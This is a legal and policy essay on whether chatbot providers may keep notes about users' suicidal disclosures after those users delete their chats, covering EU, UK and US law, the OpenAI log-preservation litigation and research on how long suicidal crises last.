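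The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, part of the "digital omnibus" package, would have kept the incapacity test. It would also have added an exception for sensitive data that turn up while a company develops or operates an AI system, provided the company took measures to avoid collecting such data and generally removed what it found. This exception would help a developer whose training data happen to mention someone's illness, but it would give little support to a provider that deliberately writes a note about a user's suicidal thoughts.

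Article 17(3) of the GDPR lists the situations in which an organisation can refuse to erase data. They include freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims, but not saving a life. A provider with a valid legal basis for keeping a note about a user's crisis may not need an exemption, because the user then has no ground for erasure. If the note is otherwise unlawful, the provider cannot refuse to erase it on safety grounds.

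Companies are most likely to rely on the exemption for legal claims. With dozens of suits over suicides pending in California, a provider could argue that any crisis transcript might become evidence. If that were enough, it could keep every such conversation for as long as a lawsuit was possible, and the right to erasure would be weakest for people with the most sensitive chats. The exemption covers only what is necessary for a claim, so there ought to be an actual dispute or a concrete reason to expect one. It also permits the provider only to keep the transcript as evidence for a court, not to consult it when the user later starts an unrelated conversation.

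Under Article 18, a user can demand restriction, which means the company stores her data but does not otherwise use them. She can do this while the company considers her objection, or if it no longer needs the chats but she needs them for her own lawsuit. The choice is hers, and a provider cannot answer a valid erasure request by offering restriction. During restriction, the company may use the data only with her consent, for legal claims, for an important public interest or to protect the rights of another person. It could therefore use a restricted note to protect the colleague in case D, but normally not to protect the woman herself, because she is not "another person".

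The GDPR's general principles apply even to a note that the provider may lawfully keep. The provider must erase the note once it has served its purpose. It must also tell users how long it will keep their data or, if it cannot name a period, how it will decide the period. OpenAI's phrase "limited time" gives users neither piece of information. A provider that checked on the woman on Thursday, found her well and kept the note for another six months would have to justify the extra time.

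### What differs in Britain

British law has a safeguarding ground that the EU's GDPR lacks. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced "recognised legitimate interests". An organisation that meets one of the conditions has a lawful basis under Article 6 without having to balance its interests against the user's. One condition is safeguarding, and the ICO's *Safeguarding condition* explains whom it covers. Everyone under 18 qualifies, and an adult qualifies if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and cannot protect herself because of those needs.

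A provider could therefore justify a short note about a suicidal 16-year-old fairly easily at this stage. Justifying one about the woman in case A would be harder. She may be at risk of harm, but many people with suicidal thoughts hold jobs, look after children and arrange their own treatment, and it is not obvious that they meet the other two parts of the test. The ICO expects organisations to take an objective view of all the information they have and to document why they think an adult is at risk. A classifier score alone would be weak evidence. The processing must also be more than useful, although it need not be absolutely essential.

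A provider that relies on a recognised legitimate interest still needs an exception from Article 9. A British provider would look to the Data Protection Act 2018, which treats safeguarding as a form of substantial public interest. The Act uses the same idea of an adult at risk, but it allows the organisation to act without consent only if the person cannot give it, the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or trying to obtain it would prejudice the person's protection.

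These conditions cover more than incapacity. A provider might argue, for example, that asking a woman in crisis whether it may keep a note would frighten her into silence. But the conditions describe cases in which the organisation has no answer from the person, and they apply much less clearly when she has already answered by pressing "delete". The provider could say that deleting a chat is not the same as refusing a safety note she had never heard of. That may be true, but the provider would then be relying on its own failure to tell her about the note.

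Britain has kept the incapacity test for the vital-interests exception. The ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?* says that an organisation relying on the exception needs no further condition under the 2018 Act. The 2025 Act makes it easier to reuse data for a new purpose when someone's life is in danger, which might matter if a provider had kept a temporary chat to fix faults and then wanted to use it for safety. But the ICO's *Vital interests compatibility condition* says that the new use still needs its own basis and, for health data, its own exception, so the incapacity test would still apply if the provider relied on the vital-interests exception.

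The safeguarding condition applies only while the person is vulnerable. After that, the ICO tells organisations to find a different basis and suggests ordinary legitimate interests, which requires the full balancing test. In case C, a British provider would have lost its safeguarding ground months before the woman asked for anything. In case D, a British provider is in a stronger position than a European one, because the recognised interests also include preventing crime. This gives it a basis for going to the police that the CJEU denied to Meta.

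### Samaritans Radar

Before chatbots, British regulators examined a crisis-detection tool called Radar, which Samaritans launched on 29 October 2014 (Responsible Data, 2016). Anyone could sign up, and the app then searched the tweets of everyone that person followed for words that might indicate distress. If it found any, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Subscribers who said yes could read advice on how to offer support.

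The app scanned tweets by people who had not signed up, and nobody told them. The charity reasoned that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Some users with mental health problems answered that the app could drive them away from Twitter, where they had found support from others by posting the kind of tweets it searched for.

Samaritans also denied that it was legally responsible for the data, and suggested that exemptions for vital interests would apply if it were. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, objected that this denial would leave the app's ordinary users with all the legal duties. The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after its launch.

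The ICO gave its view in a letter of 19 December, which the same blog later obtained and published in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The regulator found that Samaritans was responsible because it had set up the app and decided what it was for. The charity had stored Twitter users' identification numbers, every tweet the app had flagged, and a running count of flags for each person. Some of this was very likely information about mental health. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. It did not fine the charity and knew of no complaint from anyone who had suffered damage.

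Much of the letter concerns accuracy. According to figures in the media, only 4% of the alerts concerned someone who was really in trouble. The ICO doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be fair, particularly since an email from Samaritans carries weight with the person who receives it. It distinguished between whether the data correctly recorded what someone had written and whether they were a reliable basis for conclusions about that person. A chatbot provider that stores an accurate quotation from a chat still has to consider whether it is a reliable basis for conclusions about the user.

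Radar is an imperfect precedent for a safety summary. It alerted third parties, who might include an abusive former partner, whereas a summary stays inside the service, and the woman in case A wrote to the provider herself. The letter also didn't address the charity's argument about vital interests, so it doesn't settle how far that exception goes. But it does undermine the common defence that processing is fair if it has a good purpose and uses information the provider already had. The ICO accepted that Samaritans had the best of intentions, but asked whether people would have expected their words to trigger an alert.

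### Facebook's suicide detection

In January 2013, the IAPP's *Commissioner to investigate suicide alert plan* (2013) reported that the Irish data protection authority was looking into an arrangement under which users could report a worrying profile to Facebook, which would then involve Samaritans. The authority wanted to know the legal basis, "if any", for such disclosures.

In 2017 Facebook began using AI to find posts by people who might be suicidal, without waiting for another user to report them. It said the system would eventually be available everywhere except the EU. According to WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why*, a spokesperson attributed the exclusion to local sensitivities and did not mention data protection law. In VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*, the lawyer Ashley Winton argued that software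 that infers depression or another medical condition would need every user's explicit consent.

Early in 2019 Facebook told the Irish regulator, by then called the Data Protection Commission, that it wanted to bring an expanded version of its suicide-detection tool to Europe. According to the regulator's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), algorithms would monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram, identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and pass their details to the police and voluntary organisations. Facebook relied on the public-interest exception in Article 9. The regulator questioned the legal basis and the safeguards for sensitive data, and suggested that the company consult public health authorities first.

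Instagram said publicly that privacy law kept it from finding and removing harmful posts in Europe. The regulator disputed this, replying that Facebook's proposal "goes much further than simply the removal and moderation of content" (GDPR.Report, *European privacy laws to blame for continued self harm content says Instagram*, 2020). Late in 2020, Facebook proposed a narrower version that would only remove posts that broke its rules. The regulator had no significant concerns about this version, as long as moderation remained its sole purpose.

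Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the smaller version in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). In the EU, the software could now make a post less visible, or delete it if the software was very confident that the post broke the rules. It could not send the post to staff who might direct the writer to a helpline or call an ambulance. Staff could review an EU post with the software's help only if another user had reported it, according to The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*.

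The compromise protected other users from seeing the post but did little for the person who wrote it. In the United States, Mosseri said, software had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. That figure measures how much the referrals depended on automated detection, but not how many of those people were in danger or how many the referral helped.

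The Irish regulator never ruled the larger tool illegal. In The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), Helen Dixon, who then led the authority, called it a "project that needed further thinking and analysis" and said Facebook had accepted that view. Facebook had tried to rely on a public interest without pointing to a health authority that wanted the tool. A company with a better legal argument, or more patience, might have got a different answer.

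In April 2022, after talks with the British health department and the ICO, Meta switched on the fuller version in the UK. Its software could now pass posts to reviewers, who could contact Samaritans or the emergency services. The main articles of the GDPR then had almost the same wording in Britain and the EU. The safeguarding condition in the 2018 Act may explain part of the difference between Meta's practice in the two places, though Mosseri did not name the legal basis. The health department's involvement may also explain some of it, since the Irish regulator had recommended roughly that.

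A safety summary falls between the two versions that the Irish regulator considered. Like the larger tool, it records a judgement about a person's state of mind, and it is meant to influence what happens to that person rather than to tidy up a public page. But it isn't shared outside the company. A European provider could build on what worked for Facebook and bring the regulator a narrow proposal for a note that has a published expiry date and is used only to change the chatbot's reply. The provider would still have to explain what happens when the user presses "delete".

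## American deletion rights, crisis-protocol laws and the order to preserve deleted chats

Unlike a European chatbot company, an American one does not need a legal ground to keep a note about a user's crisis. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the company may keep the note unless a particular statute or its own promises prevent it. Some states now require chatbot companies to look out for suicidal users, and some let people have their data deleted. California and Washington State do both, so this section considers case B as if the woman lived in each state in turn.

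### What the crisis-protocol laws require

New York's law came first. Anyone who offers an "AI companion" must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must then refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 line (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

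California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral for users who express thoughts of either. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has similar rules and also covers eating disorders. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Oregon passed its own version the same year, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) compares the two states' laws.

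| State | What the company must do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | What it must report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Refer the user to a crisis service | Nothing under the protocol section |
| California | Refer the user to a crisis service | Its protocols and, from July 2027, the yearly number of referrals, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Washington | Refer the user, through software or a person | Its protocols and the yearly number of referrals, on its website and in the app |
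| Oregon | Refer the user, and do more if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts | Its protocols and the yearly number of referrals |

If the woman in case B writes to a companion chatbot in California on Monday night, the company has to notice the signs of crisis, show her a helpline number and count that it did so. It does not have to keep her words or a record that she was the person who saw the helpline number. California also bans identifiers and personal information from the report.

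Under these laws, companies count referrals, not people. A thousand referrals could mean a thousand people who each received one, or fifty people who each received twenty. To tell these cases apart, the company would need to keep a record of each user so that it could recognise repeat referrals to the same person.

An earlier draft of SB 243, summarised in a bill analysis by the California Legislature, would have required the company to count how often it detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular independent audits. The final law requires a count of referrals instead, with no audits. This removes a reason to keep the chats, but it also means outsiders cannot check the count. A low count could mean that few users were in crisis, or that the company's detector missed most of them.

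Oregon's law comes closest to requiring companies to keep a sign of a crisis. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must follow clinical best practice for further intervention. If that duty also covers a user who returns in a new chat the next day, the company needs a record of the first referral, though recording only the account and the date would be enough.

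Although SB 243 requires companies to report only totals, the risk of lawsuits may also lead a cautious company to keep records on individual users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a company accused of never showing a helpline number will want proof that it did. A log with the account, the time and the word "referral" would provide that proof, but anyone who read it could guess that the user had talked about suicide.

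Under New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions falls outside this definition, so a company could avoid the duty to detect a crisis by removing that memory. A chatbot that asked the woman on Thursday how she has been would look slightly more like an AI companion.

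In Washington, a chatbot may not simulate distress, loneliness or guilt to keep a minor from deleting her account. It also may not remind her to come back for emotional support. Asking how she is doing after she opens the chat herself is easier to reconcile with the ban on reminders than sending a phone notification inviting her to talk.

The New York, California and Washington laws cover suicide and self-harm but not threats to other people, so they impose no duty in case D.

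### California's right to delete

Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. The business normally has 45 days, and can extend this once by another 45. Subdivision (d) lets it refuse if it reasonably needs the information for one of eight purposes:

1. completing a transaction, or providing a service that the consumer asked for or could reasonably expect;
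2. helping to ensure "security and integrity";
3. finding and repairing faults;
4. exercising free speech or another legal right;
5. complying with the state's law on official access to electronic communications;
6. certain research, if the consumer gave informed consent;
7. internal uses that fit the consumer's expectations and the context in which she gave the information;
8. complying with a legal obligation.

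SB 243 doesn't supply the legal obligation in the last item, because a company can comply with it by keeping only a count of crisis referrals. The law also leaves duties under other laws intact, so it can't be read as permission to ignore a deletion request.

The company's best argument is the second exception, because the Act defines security and integrity to include a business's ability "to ensure the physical safety of natural persons", and a woman who said on Monday that she would kill herself may not be safe. Unlike the European rule on health data, this exception doesn't depend on whether she can consent. Keeping the information must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and keeping two sentences for a few days might meet that test. Keeping the transcript would be harder to justify, as would keeping even the two sentences in case C, where the danger has passed.

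A court might not read the exception this way. The Act's regulations use the same words about physical safety in a separate rule on sensitive information, and give the example of a business telling the police someone's location to help them investigate an alleged kidnapping. That disclosure gives immediate help to a particular person in an emergency. A note kept in case the user says something ambiguous later in the week is less like that example, though the words are broad enough to cover it.

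Even when the exception lets a business refuse part of a deletion request, the regulations require it to explain why, delete everything the exception doesn't cover, and use what it keeps only for the purpose of the exception. In case B, the company would have to tell the user that it had kept a note, and it could not use the note to train a model.

The company may argue that pressing "delete" in an app is not a formal request, because it takes formal requests through a separate privacy page. But under the regulations, a business that gets a request through the wrong channel must either treat it as valid or tell the person how to submit it correctly.

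A company could also argue that the deletion right does not cover the note, because the right applies to information collected from the consumer and the company inferred the classifier score itself. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that such inferences are personal information, which a business must show consumers who ask for it. But that opinion concerned the right of access, which is broader under the statute than the right to deletion. The company's argument has some merit for a bare score, but much less for a summary that repeats what she typed. If it succeeded, she could demand to see the score but could not have it deleted.

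### Washington's rules for health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, gives a company much less freedom to keep data after a deletion request. It protects consumer health data, which is information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health status. This includes data that a company infers "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a pregnancy prediction score that a retailer calculates from a customer's shopping. A score for suicidal intent calculated from a chat is at least as clearly about health.

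A company may collect such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer has requested. The Act defines "collect" to include retaining and inferring, so the company needs one justification for producing the score on Monday night and another for still having it on Thursday.

The woman in case B has a right to have the data deleted, including from archives and backups, though the company may take up to six months to delete those copies. It must also pass her request on to anyone it shared the data with. The Act exempts whole classes of records, such as those under HIPAA, but has no exception for protecting the life of the person who asks. A company can use health data to deal with security incidents, fraud, harassment or activity that is illegal under state or federal law, but it must prove that the exemption applies.

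Suicide is not a crime in Washington, so that exception does not help the company in case B, even if its staff fear for the woman. It probably does help in case D, because a threat to kill someone can be a crime. So the company could keep the man's threat against a colleague after he deleted it, along with any health information needed to deal with it, but would have to delete the woman's threat of suicide.

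From January 2027 Washington will require detection under one statute and restrict inference under the other, but the two can be compatible. A company cannot legally offer a companion chatbot there without looking for suicidal statements, so it can argue that detecting them is necessary to provide the service a user requested. Once it has shown her the helpline number and counted the referral, it can no longer rely on that argument, and it needs her consent to keep a note for later. The Act that restricts inference does not let a company obtain this consent through its general terms, and she can withdraw it. A user in Washington could therefore choose, while well, to have a note kept, but making her wait to cancel it is risky because the company must honour her withdrawal without undue delay.

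The rules are stronger than the means of enforcing them. Both Washington statutes rely on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets the attorney general or a private person sue. Private plaintiffs must show injury to their business or property, and Washington courts do not count personal injury. Someone who found out that a company had kept a note about her suicidal thoughts would have difficulty putting a dollar value on the harm. California's privacy law also leaves most deletion disputes to regulators.

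### When a company promises to delete

In states without such laws, a user's main protection is whatever the company has promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo app, Ever, had told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, until at least October 2019 the company kept those pictures indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete them, along with models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

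A second case more closely resembles keeping a safety summary. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. The government alleged, among other things, that Amazon kept written transcripts of children's voice recordings after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law. A chatbot company that erases a transcript but keeps a summary of it has done something similar, unless it told the user.

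OpenAI's help pages mention exceptions for security, legal and safety reasons, so keeping a safety copy does not make the pages false. But the FTC judges the overall impression and does not accept fine print as a defense for a prominent claim that it contradicts. A button marked "delete", or a mode described as leaving no history, could still mislead people who never open the help pages.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive promise, and Amazon's penalty came under a children's privacy law. The agency's authority mostly does not reach nonprofits, which makes it a poor remedy when a helpline breaks a promise. A company can also avoid a deception claim by promising less, though applying a weaker promise to data it already holds would be harder. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading products, for changing its privacy policy retroactively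 and renting out customers' information.

A court can also force a company to break its promise to delete chats, as happened to OpenAI in 2025 for hundreds of millions of users.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations followed. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

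On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user or a privacy law required the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order included temporary chats (LexBlog, *Too Big to Preserve*, 2025; Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, 2025).

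According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with zero data retention, so large organisations kept the control over deletion that private individuals lost.

The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Wang asking her to reconsider. It argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, more than any expert could read, and that nobody had shown the deleted ones were different. It also said the order made it break commitments to its users, such as a person who tries to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status.

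Wang refused on 16 May. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete more often than others, the remaining chats are a biased sample, and OpenAI had not addressed this. But she invited both sides to suggest a narrower solution. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

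That inference is statistically reasonable, but people also delete chats for reasons unrelated to newspapers. If the woman in case B had written and deleted Monday's message in June 2025, the order would have required OpenAI to keep it because other users might have been reading articles for free. Keeping it would not have made her safer, because OpenAI stored the data separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and barred any use except meeting legal obligations. On Thursday the company would still have had her message, but ChatGPT could not have used that copy to ask how she was.

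With both sides' agreement, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI kept preserving the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites.

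OpenAI says the data it still holds comes from April to September 2025. The order was issued in May, but a chat deleted in mid-April would still have been within the 30-day period before permanent erasure. The stipulation sets no date for erasing this data, so an American who deleted a chat about a crisis that summer could not know when it would be gone. The order no longer covered someone who did the same in Dublin.

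A short retention period gives only limited protection against such an order. This one applied only from May onwards, so it could not recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. But it suspended the deletion of all chats still waiting to be erased, and of everything users wrote until September. A promise to delete chats within 72 hours would have failed in the same way as a promise to delete them within 30 days. The order did not affect developers with zero data retention, because OpenAI never logged their conversations.

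### The fight over 20 million chats

Besides having chats preserved, the news organisations wanted to read some of them. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts their original demand at 1.4 billion conversations. The Decoder reports that they demanded 120 million and that OpenAI offered 20 million.

OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million. It proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, such as those containing text from a Times article. The plaintiffs refused, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in anonymised form, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. In its objection, *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal court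 had ever ordered.

Wang declined to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had found sufficient: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the material. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but reasoned that they had voluntarily submitted their communications to OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). He also held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome way of producing the evidence.

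The argument that the chats are relevant is stronger than OpenAI has publicly suggested. OpenAI claims fair use, which depends partly on how people use ChatGPT and whether it replaces newspapers. Even chats that contain no news can help to show this. By the same argument, any conversation could be relevant, including one about suicide. If only one chat in 10,000 contained a crisis disclosure, the sample of 20 million chats would include 2,000.

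OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It should not include chats that users had successfully deleted before the sample was drawn, so ordinary deletion did protect some people. The readers of the sampled chats are the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants, who have no interest in identifying anyone in crisis and would face penalties for leaking. The likely harm to any one user is therefore small, even though a detailed message can identify its writer without a name.

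Thorough anonymisation makes the evidence less useful, and the parties are now fighting about that too. On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, reports that they accuse it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. Darth Sahara (2026), a Russian technology reporter, writes in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* that they also allege OpenAI did not disclose two samples of about 10 million and 78 million chats, and that 19 billion redactions made the data unfit for analysis. If all the redactions were in the 20 million chats, that would be an average of about 950 per chat.

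OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of continuing to try to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In September 2026 the New York Times asked for judgment without a trial, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’* describes the case as ongoing.

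OpenAI has its own interest in the privacy argument, because the logs could help prove the case against it. Ryan Kriger, who lectures at the University of Vermont, made a fair criticism in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* when he said that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with.

### What a safety record can become

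The newspapers' lawsuit reached suicidal users' conversations, although none of the newspapers wanted to know who was suicidal, because a court considers whether a company has relevant material, regardless of why the company kept it. A company that stored crisis signals could face the same kind of demand. An insurer in a dispute over a life policy could ask for a note about a user's suicidal thoughts, and so could a former husband in a custody case. The Stored Communications Act might block some private demands for the content of messages, if it covers chatbots at all, but a litigant could ask the user to request a copy from the company.

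A company can promise its users that it will resist an order to preserve deleted chats, as OpenAI did at considerable expense, but not that it will win. The users were not parties to the case, and most of them probably learned about the order from the news, if at all. California's rule that a business may use retained data only for the purpose of the exception that let it keep the data does not protect users here either, because the Act lets businesses comply with court orders.

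Even a two-sentence note about the woman in case B could hurt her in court, because a hostile lawyer could quote it and it would lack the context that might explain it. The lawyer could not quote a note that had expired before any preservation order arrived.

In November 2025, as part of its response to the fight over the logs, OpenAI said it was working on client-side encryption that would make messages unreadable even to the company. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. A court could still order OpenAI to preserve the encrypted messages, but the company could not disclose their contents. Anything passed to the reviewers would be readable, though, and would include some of the most sensitive conversations.

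The remaining protection would be a legal privilege for crisis disclosures to chatbots, like the one for psychotherapy. A state could create one, but federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims such as copyright, so a Californian privilege would not have bound Wang. For the privilege to apply to such claims, Congress or the federal courts would have to recognise it.

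## How much a kept signal helps, and what keeping it costs

A note about Monday's message is useful on Thursday only if the message still gives some indication of the woman's danger. Researchers have measured how quickly suicidal thoughts come and go. How long a message stays informative depends on whether the aim is to track a person's state from hour to hour or to identify who is at risk over the following months.

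### From hour to hour

Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, followed 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For 42 days, an app asked them several times a day how strongly they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to. On some days it also asked every ten minutes for an hour. The researchers estimated from more than 20,000 answers that a period of stronger suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's intent helped predict their later intent for two to three hours, and their desire helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours.

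In case A, about 64 hours pass between 11 p.m. on Monday and 3 p.m. on Thursday. By then, how strongly she felt on Monday is almost no guide to how she feels.

The note still has some value. The statistical model assumes that each person varies around her own usual level, and the 20 hours describe how long a departure from that level lasts. These usual levels differ from person to person, and the differences persist. Coppersmith and colleagues report that half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts on at least 1,825 days of their lives, or five years in total. So on Thursday ChatGPT can't tell from the note whether she wants to die, but it can tell that she was recently in a state that often returns. That is a good reason to ask her how she is, but not to assume the answer.

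The same study suggests that a chatbot company will tend to misjudge how long a crisis lasted. Using only the answers given hours apart, the researchers estimated the length of a spell of severe suicidal desire at 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute questions, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. A company sees a user only when she writes, so two alarming messages a day apart may look like one long crisis when they came from two short ones.

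Thoughts of self-injury without suicidal intent fluctuate about as much. In *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment*, patients rated such thoughts and urges on their phones. Two ratings made less than two hours apart differed substantially about 23% of the time.

### How long people think about it before an attempt

Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian university hospital within three days of a suicide attempt (*The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, 2009). Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about it for at least a day. Kattimani and colleagues found a median duration of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide (*Duration of suicide process among suicide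 attempters*).

No retention period helps someone who goes from first thought to attempt in ten minutes. If she writes to a chatbot at all, its immediate reply is what matters.

A user can have disclosed suicidal thoughts earlier in the same episode only if the thoughts began before the day of the attempt. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) covers 2,274 people who came to emergency departments in northern Japan after an attempt. The thoughts had begun the same day for 59.7% of them, two to seven days before for 21.6%, and earlier for 18.6%. A note kept for a week could therefore have linked an earlier disclosure to the day of the attempt for at most about 40% of these patients, and only if they had told a chatbot.

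That 40% may include many of the people in most danger. In Otsuka and colleagues' data, 3.3% of people who had been thinking about suicide for more than a week died, compared with 1.2% in each of the other groups. Deisenhammer and colleagues found stronger suicidal intent among patients whose thoughts had lasted longer than ten minutes.

A sudden attempt can also follow an earlier crisis. Of the Japanese patients whose suicidal thoughts began on the day of their attempt, 45% had harmed themselves or attempted suicide in the previous year. A company that kept notes for a year might therefore have had a record of crises that a week's notes would have missed. It is less clear whether an old note would have helped, since it would have shown that the person was vulnerable but not that an attempt was imminent.

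All these figures depend on memory. People asked after an attempt may not remember when the thoughts started, or may prefer to describe the attempt as sudden. Almost all of them survived, and Deisenhammer and colleagues caution that the course of events may differ for people who die.

### The weeks and months after a crisis

The best figures on how suicide risk declines come from studies of psychiatric patients after they leave hospital. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month* pooled 34 papers and found 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge and 2,060 in the first month, as quoted in *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk*. A second meta-analysis, reported in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Risk Remains Elevated for Years* (2017), found a rate of 1,132 within three months, 654 in studies that followed patients for three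 months to a year, and still 277 in studies that followed them for more than ten years.

*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that these are yearly rates, even when they describe a single week. A rate of 2,950 for the first week means that about 3% of patients would die in a year if the first week's danger lasted all year, not that 3% die in that week. The table converts the rates into deaths, using 654 as the rate for a full year, although some of the studies behind it were shorter.

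| Time since discharge | Suicides so far per 100,000 patients | Share of the first year's suicides | Suicides per day since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 57 | 9% | 8.1 |
| 30 days | 169 | 26% | 4.9 |
| 3 months | 283 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 654 | 100% | 1.4 |

The shares are rough because the table combines two meta-analyses of different studies. Short studies tend to find higher rates, so the true total for a year is probably lower than 654 and the early weeks account for somewhat more of it than the table shows.

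The daily risk of death is highest at the start and falls by about five-sixths over the year. Most of the first year's deaths still come after day 30, because that period is much longer. To cover most of the deaths, a provider would have to keep its notes for months, though a note would be less likely to matter on each later day.

Even within the first week after patients leave psychiatric care, the risk of suicide is higher in the first few days. *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients* reports that 826 patients in England and Wales died by suicide within a week of discharge between 1997 and 2016, 428 of them within three days.

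*Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) covers all 140 adults in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving a psychiatric ward. Half of them died within 32 days, so a note made at discharge that expired after 30 days would have been gone before about half of these deaths. Doctors' last notes before discharge recorded suicidal thoughts for only 23 of the 140. Patients with such a record did not die significantly sooner than the others, so the record gave no useful indication of when a patient would die. The study can't show whether recorded thoughts predict who dies, because it included only people who had died.

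Most people who tell a chatbot that they want to die have not recently been discharged from a psychiatric ward. Discharged patients have illnesses serious enough to need hospital admission, and some of their later risk probably comes from the illness rather than from the crisis that led to the admission. The woman in case A likely has a much lower absolute risk. After her crisis, her risk might fall faster or slower than theirs, but nobody has measured the rate.

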